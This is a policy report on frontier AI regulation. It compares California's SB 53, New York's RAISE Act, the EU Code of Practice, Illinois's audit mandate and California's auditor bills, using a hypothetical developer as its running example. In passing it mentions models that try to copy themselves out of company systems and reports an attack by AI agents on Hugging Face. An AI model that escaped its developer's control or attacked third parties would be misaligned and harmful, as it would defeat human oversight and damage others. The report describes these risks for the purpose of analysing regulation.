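Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), it was the only major developer to support the bill openly, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. Anthropic's (2025) main argument was that, without a law, companies might cut back their safety work and publish less to keep up with their rivals. A company that spends weeks installing safeguards loses time to one that doesn't. If every large developer has to publish a framework and follow it, none can gain an advantage by quietly ignoring its own.

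A binding framework can also change arguments inside a company. When a safety engineer at Larkfield warns that X isn't ready, executives who want to launch on schedule have to disregard a legal duty as well as a colleague's warning. The working group had pointed out that an employee who reported a breach of company safety policy might have no protection, because many whistleblower laws cover only violations of law. SB 53 largely solves this by making a breach of the framework a violation of law. It protects employees from retaliation if they report a breach to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to fix it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter.

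Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have these rights. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed that X was missing would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact and which covers reports that an employer has broken the law.

SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its safety commitments. In February 2026, the month after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. At most, the act required it to publish the change and give reasons. That requirement is still useful, because a company that has to explain a weaker commitment in public may decide to keep the stronger one. If the company goes ahead, journalists and legislators can question it about the change.

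A common baseline helps when a company discloses little voluntarily. Tran gives the example of xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. A voluntary system can do little about a company that doesn't mind the criticism. SB 53 requires every large developer to cover the same topics and publish the same release reports, so readers can at least compare them and notice when one company has written much less than its competitors.

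The act is also flexible, because a developer can replace an outdated threshold by publishing a new one. Anthropic contrasted this with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The argument persuaded some of that bill's opponents. Tran reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks and Dean Ball all praised SB 53 as more balanced. Ball did so even though SB 53 goes further than the disclosure duty he has proposed, by requiring a company to carry out the plan it publishes.

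### What the law leaves to the company

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. The group argues that nothing in the act prevents a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't consider them important. It also quotes Newsom as calling the law "a little, not enough".

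A supporter can reply that no major developer would publish a framework that openly promises nothing, because it would alarm customers and staff and be very useful to anyone who later sued the company for negligence. This is probably right, but the reply is less convincing for a framework that promises "appropriate" safeguards at "suitable" times over forty pages, which is closer to what companies write when they want to keep their options open. Such a framework covers all ten topics and is very hard to violate.

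A separate problem is that SB 53 does not provide for anyone to check whether companies keep their promises. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions, so Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. The working group had warned that transparency alone was insufficient and that companies' claims needed independent validation. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, a phrase Anthropic also used in praising the bill.

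The act helps somewhat by punishing false statements, requiring transparency reports to disclose how far outside evaluators took part, and letting employees report what they see. But the legislature removed contractors from the bill, so the outside testers a company hires to probe its models lost their protection, even though they may be among the first to notice that a safeguard doesn't work. The case for mandatory auditors starts from this gap.

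The critics' third complaint is that SB 53 imposes no general duty on a company to act when it knows its model is dangerous. If Larkfield's own tests showed that a released model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the company would have to act only if its framework or some other law required it to. The July draft would at least have required a developer that released a model posing a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons.

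This argument is hard to answer. The best reason for leaving safeguards to companies is that nobody yet knows which thresholds and tests are right, but that reason loses most of its force once a company has concluded, by its own tests, that the danger is real. A supporter of leaving safeguards to companies can reply that negligence law already punishes a company that ignores a danger it knows about, and that a written assessment would make negligence easy to prove. But that again relies on courts, which would mostly act after the catastrophe.

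In a joint letter that the Assembly committee quotes, three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, objected that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could penalise them. They also argued that the revenue threshold exempted small but potentially dangerous developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. The working group had given the same example when it cautioned against setting the threshold by company size. The legislature partly accepted this argument, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

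### Whether Congress should copy it

Anthropic, the main corporate supporter of California's SB 53, backed the law partly because nothing better was available. It wrote that it would have preferred a federal law to "a patchwork of state regulations", but that the technology would advance before Washington reached consensus. It also shared some of the critics' complaints. It asked for more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models and proposed letting regulators update the rules.

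The power to update matters more in a federal law than in a state one. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can fix SB 53 fairly easily. To help it do so, the act requires the Department of Technology to recommend new definitions of the covered models and developers every year. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree on the change. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants any federal version to let an agency change which developers are covered and what their frameworks must contain, set standards through a formal process, and respond in an emergency. A law with all of those powers would do much more than codify companies' own frameworks.

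### New York's RAISE Act

New York, like California, moved from a law that set its own safety standard to one that mostly enforces the company's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in 2025, prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", much as SB 1047 would have. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

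Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but had already agreed with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original article with a text that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. They also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

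The two states now use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten topics. Both give a company 30 days to publish a material change. Larkfield would get the same three results in New York as in California. The main differences are these:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" the ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" them |
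| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
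| Power to add duties | None; an agency recommends new definitions to the legislature | The regulator can add reporting and publication requirements |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who work on critical safety risks | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, treats the two states' framework duties as identical. But the words "in detail" in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* suggest that the duties differ. A developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" has arguably described its approach, as California requires. It would have more trouble persuading a New York court that it had described its handling of the risk in detail. New York may therefore have a modest remedy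 for vague frameworks, though still none for weak ones, since Larkfield could comply by describing inadequate safeguards in great detail.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The act sets no safety test that a company has to pass before it can file, so the registration rule is less strict than a safety licence. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

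New York's new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), matters more. It is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and it administers the act and can write rules under it. It can, for example, require companies to send it their frameworks or to publish more information after an incident. California has no equivalent office, and its companies send their reports to an emergency services agency that has no power to demand a better framework.

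The state has also started building the capacity to use these powers. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. The act gives DIGIT no express power to reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak, but Larkfield may promise more because it would be writing for an expert reader who can ask for more information. Hochul said in September that she would look for ways to build on the law in the coming months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

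## The European approach: company frameworks judged against a common code

California and New York can punish Larkfield for breaking its promise about High cyber capability, but they can do much less if the promise itself was weak. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models regardless of what they have promised. A code of practice describes the kind of company framework that would satisfy those duties.

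### From the AI Act to a company's own document

Article 55 of the act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* quotes the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. There is no revenue test.

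Providers of these models have four main duties, the first three of which appear in RGPD's *Article 55*. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from developing, selling and using the model. They must track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

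Larkfield could read all of this and still not know how many tests to run or when a risk is low enough. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to draft one for general-purpose models and published it on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. It sets out ten commitments and the measures each involves.

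The code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but under its own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A European harmonised standard would give providers firmer protection, because a company that met one would be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covered. A July 2026 amendment to Article 56, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the act's duties and to publish its view of their adequacy.

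Under the code, each company writes its own Safety and Security Framework, which describes when it will test, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards it will need at each level and who is responsible. Within five business days of approving the framework or any update, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

### What a self-written policy could leave out

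A company that writes a purely voluntary policy chooses which risks to cover, but a signatory of the code must always cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation would be new to several company frameworks. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that range from major accidents to threats to democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each risk they identify could occur.

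For each of the four required risks, the company must define risk tiers, which are the code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do. The company must forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable.

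The company must include a safety margin in this decision to allow for tests that missed some of the model's abilities, improvements to the model after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. The margin matters most when test results are ambiguous, as they were in 2025 for abilities related to biological weapons. A company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has to count that uncertainty against release.

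If the risks are not acceptable, the company must not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until they are. It may have to restrict access, withdraw a model already on the market or add safeguards, and then it must repeat the assessment. Most company frameworks already set conditions for halting deployment or development, and the code makes such conditions standard.

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can examine more than the scores. A company generally has to update the report at least every six months for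 its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the justification.

External evaluators must also assess the model. They need relevant expertise and may not depend on the company financially or operationally, and the company must give them adequate access, time and resources. A company can skip external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. This exception should rarely help a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than its predecessors. A company can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early (the code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days) but could not appoint qualified ones. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

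After release, the company must report serious incidents on a fixed schedule that starts when it learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

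It owes further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

The code is unusually specific about security. A signatory must plan for attackers at least as capable as a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. It must also plan for insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company is exempt from these security requirements if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

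The code and the company divide the decisions as follows:

| | Fixed by the code | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four named risks and a structured search for others | Which other risks it identifies as systemic |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Acceptable risk | A written justification and a safety margin | How much risk to accept and how large a margin to use |
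| Safeguards | Must be appropriate and hold up against attack | Which safeguards to use |
| Release | Only if the risks are acceptable | The judgement that they are |
| External evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Who carries it out |
| Security | The minimum attacker and a list of objectives | Alternative measures that meet the objectives |
| Incident reports | Contents and deadlines | Most of the methods for detecting incidents |

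Although the European regulator sees much more than Californian officials do, the public, including journalists and researchers, may learn less than in California. Signatories need only publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself, subject to redactions.

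### Larkfield's safeguard under the code

Suppose Larkfield, still three weeks from its launch, has signed the code, and its framework calls for safeguards X at the High risk tier for cyberattacks.

If Larkfield launches without X, it breaks its commitment to implement its framework. Its Model Report has to describe the safeguards in place and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, so the AI Office would see the gap by launch day, or up to 15 business days later if it lets Larkfield delay the full report. But the legal consequence is less direct than in California, where breaking the framework is itself the violation. In Europe, Larkfield would lose its easiest way to show that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission would still have to establish that Larkfield had failed in a duty under the act, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk.

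Larkfield could drop X from the framework first, but it would have to record how and why it changed the text and give the AI Office the new version within five business days, well before the launch. The European code lacks the Californian loophole that might let Larkfield publish the change after the release. The justification also has to be about risk. Larkfield might satisfy SB 53 by saying that its main competitor launched last week, but that doesn't show that a model with High cyber capability is acceptably safe without X.

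The code differs most from SB 53 if Larkfield never promised X. The safeguards it does use must still be robust against people trying to defeat them and "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. If every competitor uses X and Larkfield's filters fail under simple attacks, Larkfield will struggle to argue that its measures are enough. It could still choose a different safeguard, Y, and show that Y works as well, or argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to need either.

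Larkfield would also gain little by setting the High tier beyond the reach of any current model, because it would then have to explain why everything below that tier was acceptable, including a model that had just done very well on hacking tests.

In this report's terms, the code extends company frameworks. No official has chosen X, and the AI Office does not have to approve the framework or the Model Report before a release. That could change in practice if the office used its powers after release to demand the same safeguard from every developer.

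### Who signed and who did not

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the others are smaller European companies. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories with a model that poses systemic risk.

xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets the act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta has signed nothing, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, confirms. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are also missing from the Commission's list.

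The code's signatories only partly overlap with the companies that made the Seoul commitments. Mistral AI had no published framework on METR's list, but it has signed the code, which requires one from any signatory with a systemic-risk model. NVIDIA, G42 and Naver have published frameworks but have not signed the code.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has all the duties in Article 55. Unless it can rely on a harmonised standard, *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta could submit its existing framework with its test results and explain how they satisfy each duty. It could leave out parts of the code, such as forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier, if it can meet the act without them.

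But the Commission needs some standard for judging an alternative, and the code is the obvious one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. A non-signatory that evaluates its models without outside help, for instance, should expect officials to ask why. The Commission says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

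### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

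Article 101 caps fines for model providers at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield had a turnover of €10 billion, it could face a fine of €300 million. The most it could pay for one violation in California is $1 million.

The office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 for the act's implementation as a whole. They also urged the Commission to pay technical experts more and hire them faster. The July 2026 amendments entitle the office to "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so they don't guarantee any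 particular number of staff.

The office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser and can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Commission first used its new powers within a month, sending formal requests for information to model providers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. One set dealt with safety and security, including independent external evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president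 for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

Such requests come before any formal finding that a company broke the rules. A company can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, sees the requests as a shift from very cooperative supervision to expecting companies to have prepared. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider under these rules or ordered an evaluation.

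Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so this is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be. It faces pressure in both directions. Soares reports that researchers and civil society groups urged it to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Nearly all the developers that matter most under Article 55 are American, and the Trump administration has attacked the EU's other digital rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

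### Whether the code is too vague to bind

The code relies heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and it sets no numerical limit on risk. A company can estimate a risk with a label such as "moderate". Two developers with similar models could therefore set very different tiers and both claim to follow the code. This looks much like the freedom SB 53 gives them.

This freedom is limited because the company has to defend its choices to a regulator. Under SB 53, Larkfield must describe its thresholds. Under the code, it must also show why they keep the risk acceptable, with evidence that officials can test against sample outputs or, if necessary, the model itself. Larkfield can still loosen its criteria after seeing a model's results, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office in a dated record.

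The code also usefully defines some of its vague terms. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. A signatory therefore can't prove that its methods are state of the art just by pointing out that its competitors do no better. This matters because even the companies' best existing practices, taken together, add up to a low standard.

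Signatories have also agreed that officials should interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That makes it harder for a company to rely on a loosely worded measure when its conduct plainly defeats that purpose.

The objection still applies to the level of acceptable risk. Suppose Larkfield openly tolerates a one-in-a-thousand annual chance that its model enables a major cyberattack, and carefully justifies the figure. An official who considers that far too high has no number in the code to cite, and would have to argue from the general duty to mitigate risk in Article 55. Until the Commission or a court decides such a case, nobody knows how much risk a company may accept.

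### Whether it is regulation by another name

The opposite complaint is that a supposedly voluntary code has become a detailed rulebook. The safety chapter and its appendices run to 40 pages and specify the strength of encryption for stored model weights, email filters against phishing and how a board might divide responsibility for risk. A company that objects can refuse to sign, but it must then persuade the same Commission that it complies by other means, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

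Much of this detail is optional even for signatories. A company can replace the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives. Officials will presume that the model structure for boards is sufficient, but a company can organise itself differently. The code also recognises that a company may find a more efficient way to reach equal or better safety. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that marks which passages derive from the code or the act, so a company doesn't have to work out the required contents from scratch.

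The binding duties come from the AI Act. If the Commission withdrew the code tomorrow, Larkfield would still have to evaluate its models and mitigate systemic risks, but with less guidance on how to do so. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, presents the code's main achievement as turning the act's high-level requirements into concrete standards. A company may reasonably object that the act goes too far, but that objection applies to the legislation rather than the code.

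The critics are right that outsiders' judgement has replaced the company's on a few points. A signatory cannot write a framework that omits harmful manipulation, allows a month to report a fatal incident or rules out external evaluation on principle. But on the questions that matter most to Larkfield, such as where High begins and whether X is the right response, its framework could be materially different and still comply.

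The burden would be harder to defend if the rules covered far more companies than the roughly five to 15 providers the drafters assumed when they wrote the safety chapter. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Small and medium-sized companies can file less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but large companies well behind the frontier get no such relief. The drafters therefore urged the Commission to raise the threshold, add tests based on capability or give providers a quick way to show that their model is not among the most advanced.

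## The case for adding independent auditors

The EU relies on officials to judge company frameworks. A government can instead leave the framework to the company and require it to hire an outside auditor to check whether it followed that framework. Larkfield would still decide what High cyber capability means and what safeguards X contain, but the auditor would check its records and report whether X was in place on launch day.

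Independent auditors would fill the largest gap in California's SB 53, which makes Larkfield liable for breaking its promise but gives nobody the job of checking whether it has. An auditor would check every year, whether or not a whistleblower had complained. Audits would also help honest companies, because customers have no good way to tell whether a competitor's claims about its safeguards are true. A government that uses private auditors needs fewer specialists of its own, which would help a regulator as thinly staffed as the EU's.

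How much an audit achieves depends on what the law asks the auditor to find out.

### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An auditor can check whether Larkfield complied with its framework, mostly by examining records such as test results, decision dates, and launch approvals.

An auditor can also judge adequacy, meaning whether the framework would keep the risk low enough if Larkfield followed it. To judge this, the auditor needs some outside standard for where High should begin and what X should contain.

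Or an auditor can assess the safety of the model itself, by attacking it and its safeguards and seeing what happens.

Larkfield could pass one of these checks and fail another:

| What happens at Larkfield | Did it follow its framework? | Is the framework adequate? | Is the model safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It installs X, but users get around X within hours | Yes | No | No |
| It uses a different safeguard, Y, without amending the framework, and Y works just as well | No | Yes | Yes |
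| It sets High beyond the reach of any model and launches without safeguards, but the model turns out to be poor at real attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| X holds up against every known attack, but hackers combine the model with new software that nobody could have tested | Yes | Yes | No |

A customer who reads that Larkfield passed an independent audit will probably assume the model is safe. If the auditor only checked compliance, that assumption could be badly wrong.

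Not every audit needs to be a safety assessment. Two competent auditors with the same records will usually agree on whether Larkfield switched X on, but they may well disagree on whether X is enough, because the science is immature. It is hard to justify fining a company over a question that divides experts. Compliance is the easiest of the three to enforce, even though checking it gives the public the least information about the danger.

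### Illinois requires a compliance audit

In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo third-party audits, according to MLex (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, copies most of SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds, the ten framework topics and the duty to comply with the framework. It adds an annual audit requirement, which starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

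The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that governs frameworks. Larkfield's auditor would ask whether the framework covered all ten topics, whether Larkfield published changes and transparency reports on time, whether it made misleading statements, and whether it did what it had promised in the framework. The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it.

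The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. Larkfield's framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before a launch. An auditor can therefore report that Larkfield skipped the review, but has no mandate to report that Larkfield reached the wrong conclusion in it.

The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out their safety duties. An auditor might report, for example, that Larkfield's head of safety can object to a launch but can't delay one, which a bare checklist would miss.

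Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Larkfield makes the redactions, on the same grounds as in California. Officials who ask to see the report still get a redacted version. The attorney general could presumably obtain the redacted passages in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect that they mattered.

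A company that doesn't get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The audit, which the company pays for, also makes other violations easier to punish. If the auditor reports that a company launched a model without taking a step its framework requires, the attorney general already has most of the evidence needed to show that the company broke its framework.

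Vague frameworks remain a problem. If Larkfield promised only "appropriate safeguards", the act would let its auditor either pass the company, because almost any safeguard fits those words, or report that the promise was too vague to check. Which option most auditors chose would determine whether companies had a reason to write clearer promises or to stay vague.

### California starts with the auditors

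Illinois requires audits but, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, has no system for licensing auditors. California's legislature, by contrast, removed audits from SB 53, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists other bills that lost their audit provisions, including bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. The committee concluded that lawmakers were interested in audits but had no good way to decide who could conduct them or what standards auditors should apply.

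On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to change this. The first is SB 813, whose signed text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The bill gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risk. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and can manage conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as misrepresenting its work or having poor cybersecurity.

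The other bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, due by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that registration involves no exam. An auditor submits its contact details, certifications, operating procedures and a service description of up to 500 words, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. But registered auditors must follow rules on independence and reporting, and the agency can remove any that break them.

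Neither law requires Larkfield to hire anyone, and SB 813 states that developers need not engage an IVO or undergo an audit before releasing a model.

An earlier draft would have given Larkfield a strong reason to hire an auditor anyway. Under the version summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a private body approved by the attorney general could certify a model as safe. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

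Lawmakers dropped the presumption. Under the signed law, the fact that a model was audited to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Larkfield's lawyers could tell a jury about the audit, and the jury could give it little weight. A court might well have admitted the evidence without SB 813, so the benefit is very small. An IVO's approval also doesn't satisfy any of Larkfield's duties under SB 53.

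Dropping the presumption was probably right while nobody knows which auditors are any good. The presumption would have rewarded developers for finding a lenient certifier, and the people harmed by a badly certified model would have borne the consequences. The drawback is that California now has a system for approving auditors but gives developers little reason to use it.

### Regulatory markets

The theory behind much of this comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who call it "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators develop their own methods and compete for clients. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that doesn't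 achieve the required outcome.

Licensed private regulators would let the government set the goal without having to work out how to reach it. A private regulator can pay competitive salaries and replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute. Suppose a state decided that no released model may give an amateur serious help in attacking a power grid. One licensed regulator might test Larkfield's model and accept X, while another might insist on a slower and more expensive package. Larkfield would presumably choose the first. That is fine if X works, and the regulator would risk losing its licence if it didn't.

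The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described SB 813 in nearly these terms when it wrote to the Assembly committee in support. The state would set outcomes such as safety and privacy, and accredited experts would verify that AI systems achieved them. The network was commenting on the June draft, which would have created a state commission to publish a minimum standard and a more advanced one. The signed law adopts the part of the theory in which government vets private experts, but it creates no commission, sets no outcomes for the experts to verify, and does not require companies to hire them.

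Even a full regulatory market would have trouble with catastrophic risk, because the government can only punish a private regulator for bad results it can see. Car accidents happen every day, so a careless regulator's clients would soon have a visibly worse record. But disasters that kill more than 50 people are very rare. A careless regulator could have a perfect record for ten years and then fail once, and withdrawing its licence at that point would be too late to prevent the disaster.

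The government could instead measure events that happen more often, such as testers breaking through the safeguards of each regulator's clients. This seems like the best available answer, but somebody has to design and run the tests and decide what failure rate is acceptable. The government would then need much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

The market is also small, with perhaps a dozen potential clients. An auditor with five clients loses a fifth of its business if one leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep each one happy.

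### Who pays the auditor

Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor and pay for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results.

California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm couldn't audit anything it had designed for Larkfield. The audit team may not include anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at Larkfield with significant responsibility for the matters under audit. Team members may not look for a job at Larkfield during the audit. An earlier version would also have banned them from working there for 12 months afterwards, but the signed law doesn't, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job there days later.

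These rules deal with the cruder conflicts of interest, but they don't stop Larkfield from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. Larkfield could even ask three firms beforehand how they would interpret "appropriate safeguards" and hire the one with the most generous answer. It would then have a good idea of the result without making the fee depend on it.

Auditors can also depend on developers for things other than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and did the work with a model from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. Few nonprofits could spend $400,000 on one investigation,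 and an investigator that needs such a gift from the company it is investigating may hesitate to upset it, though none of this shows that METR went easy on OpenAI. A closely related model might also overlook the same things as the models under investigation.

Anthropic proposed some remedies in a June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Governments could license evaluators, and could fund them directly or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator relied on a single developer for its income. Evaluators should protect confidential information but otherwise generally be free to publish what they like, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

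Pooled funding would make auditors less dependent on money from the companies they audit, but if Larkfield can still pick its auditor, a firm that wants the work has a reason to please it. The most direct solution would be for an official to assign auditors from an approved list. Neither Illinois nor California does this. Companies would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and the state would have to know enough to compile a decent list.

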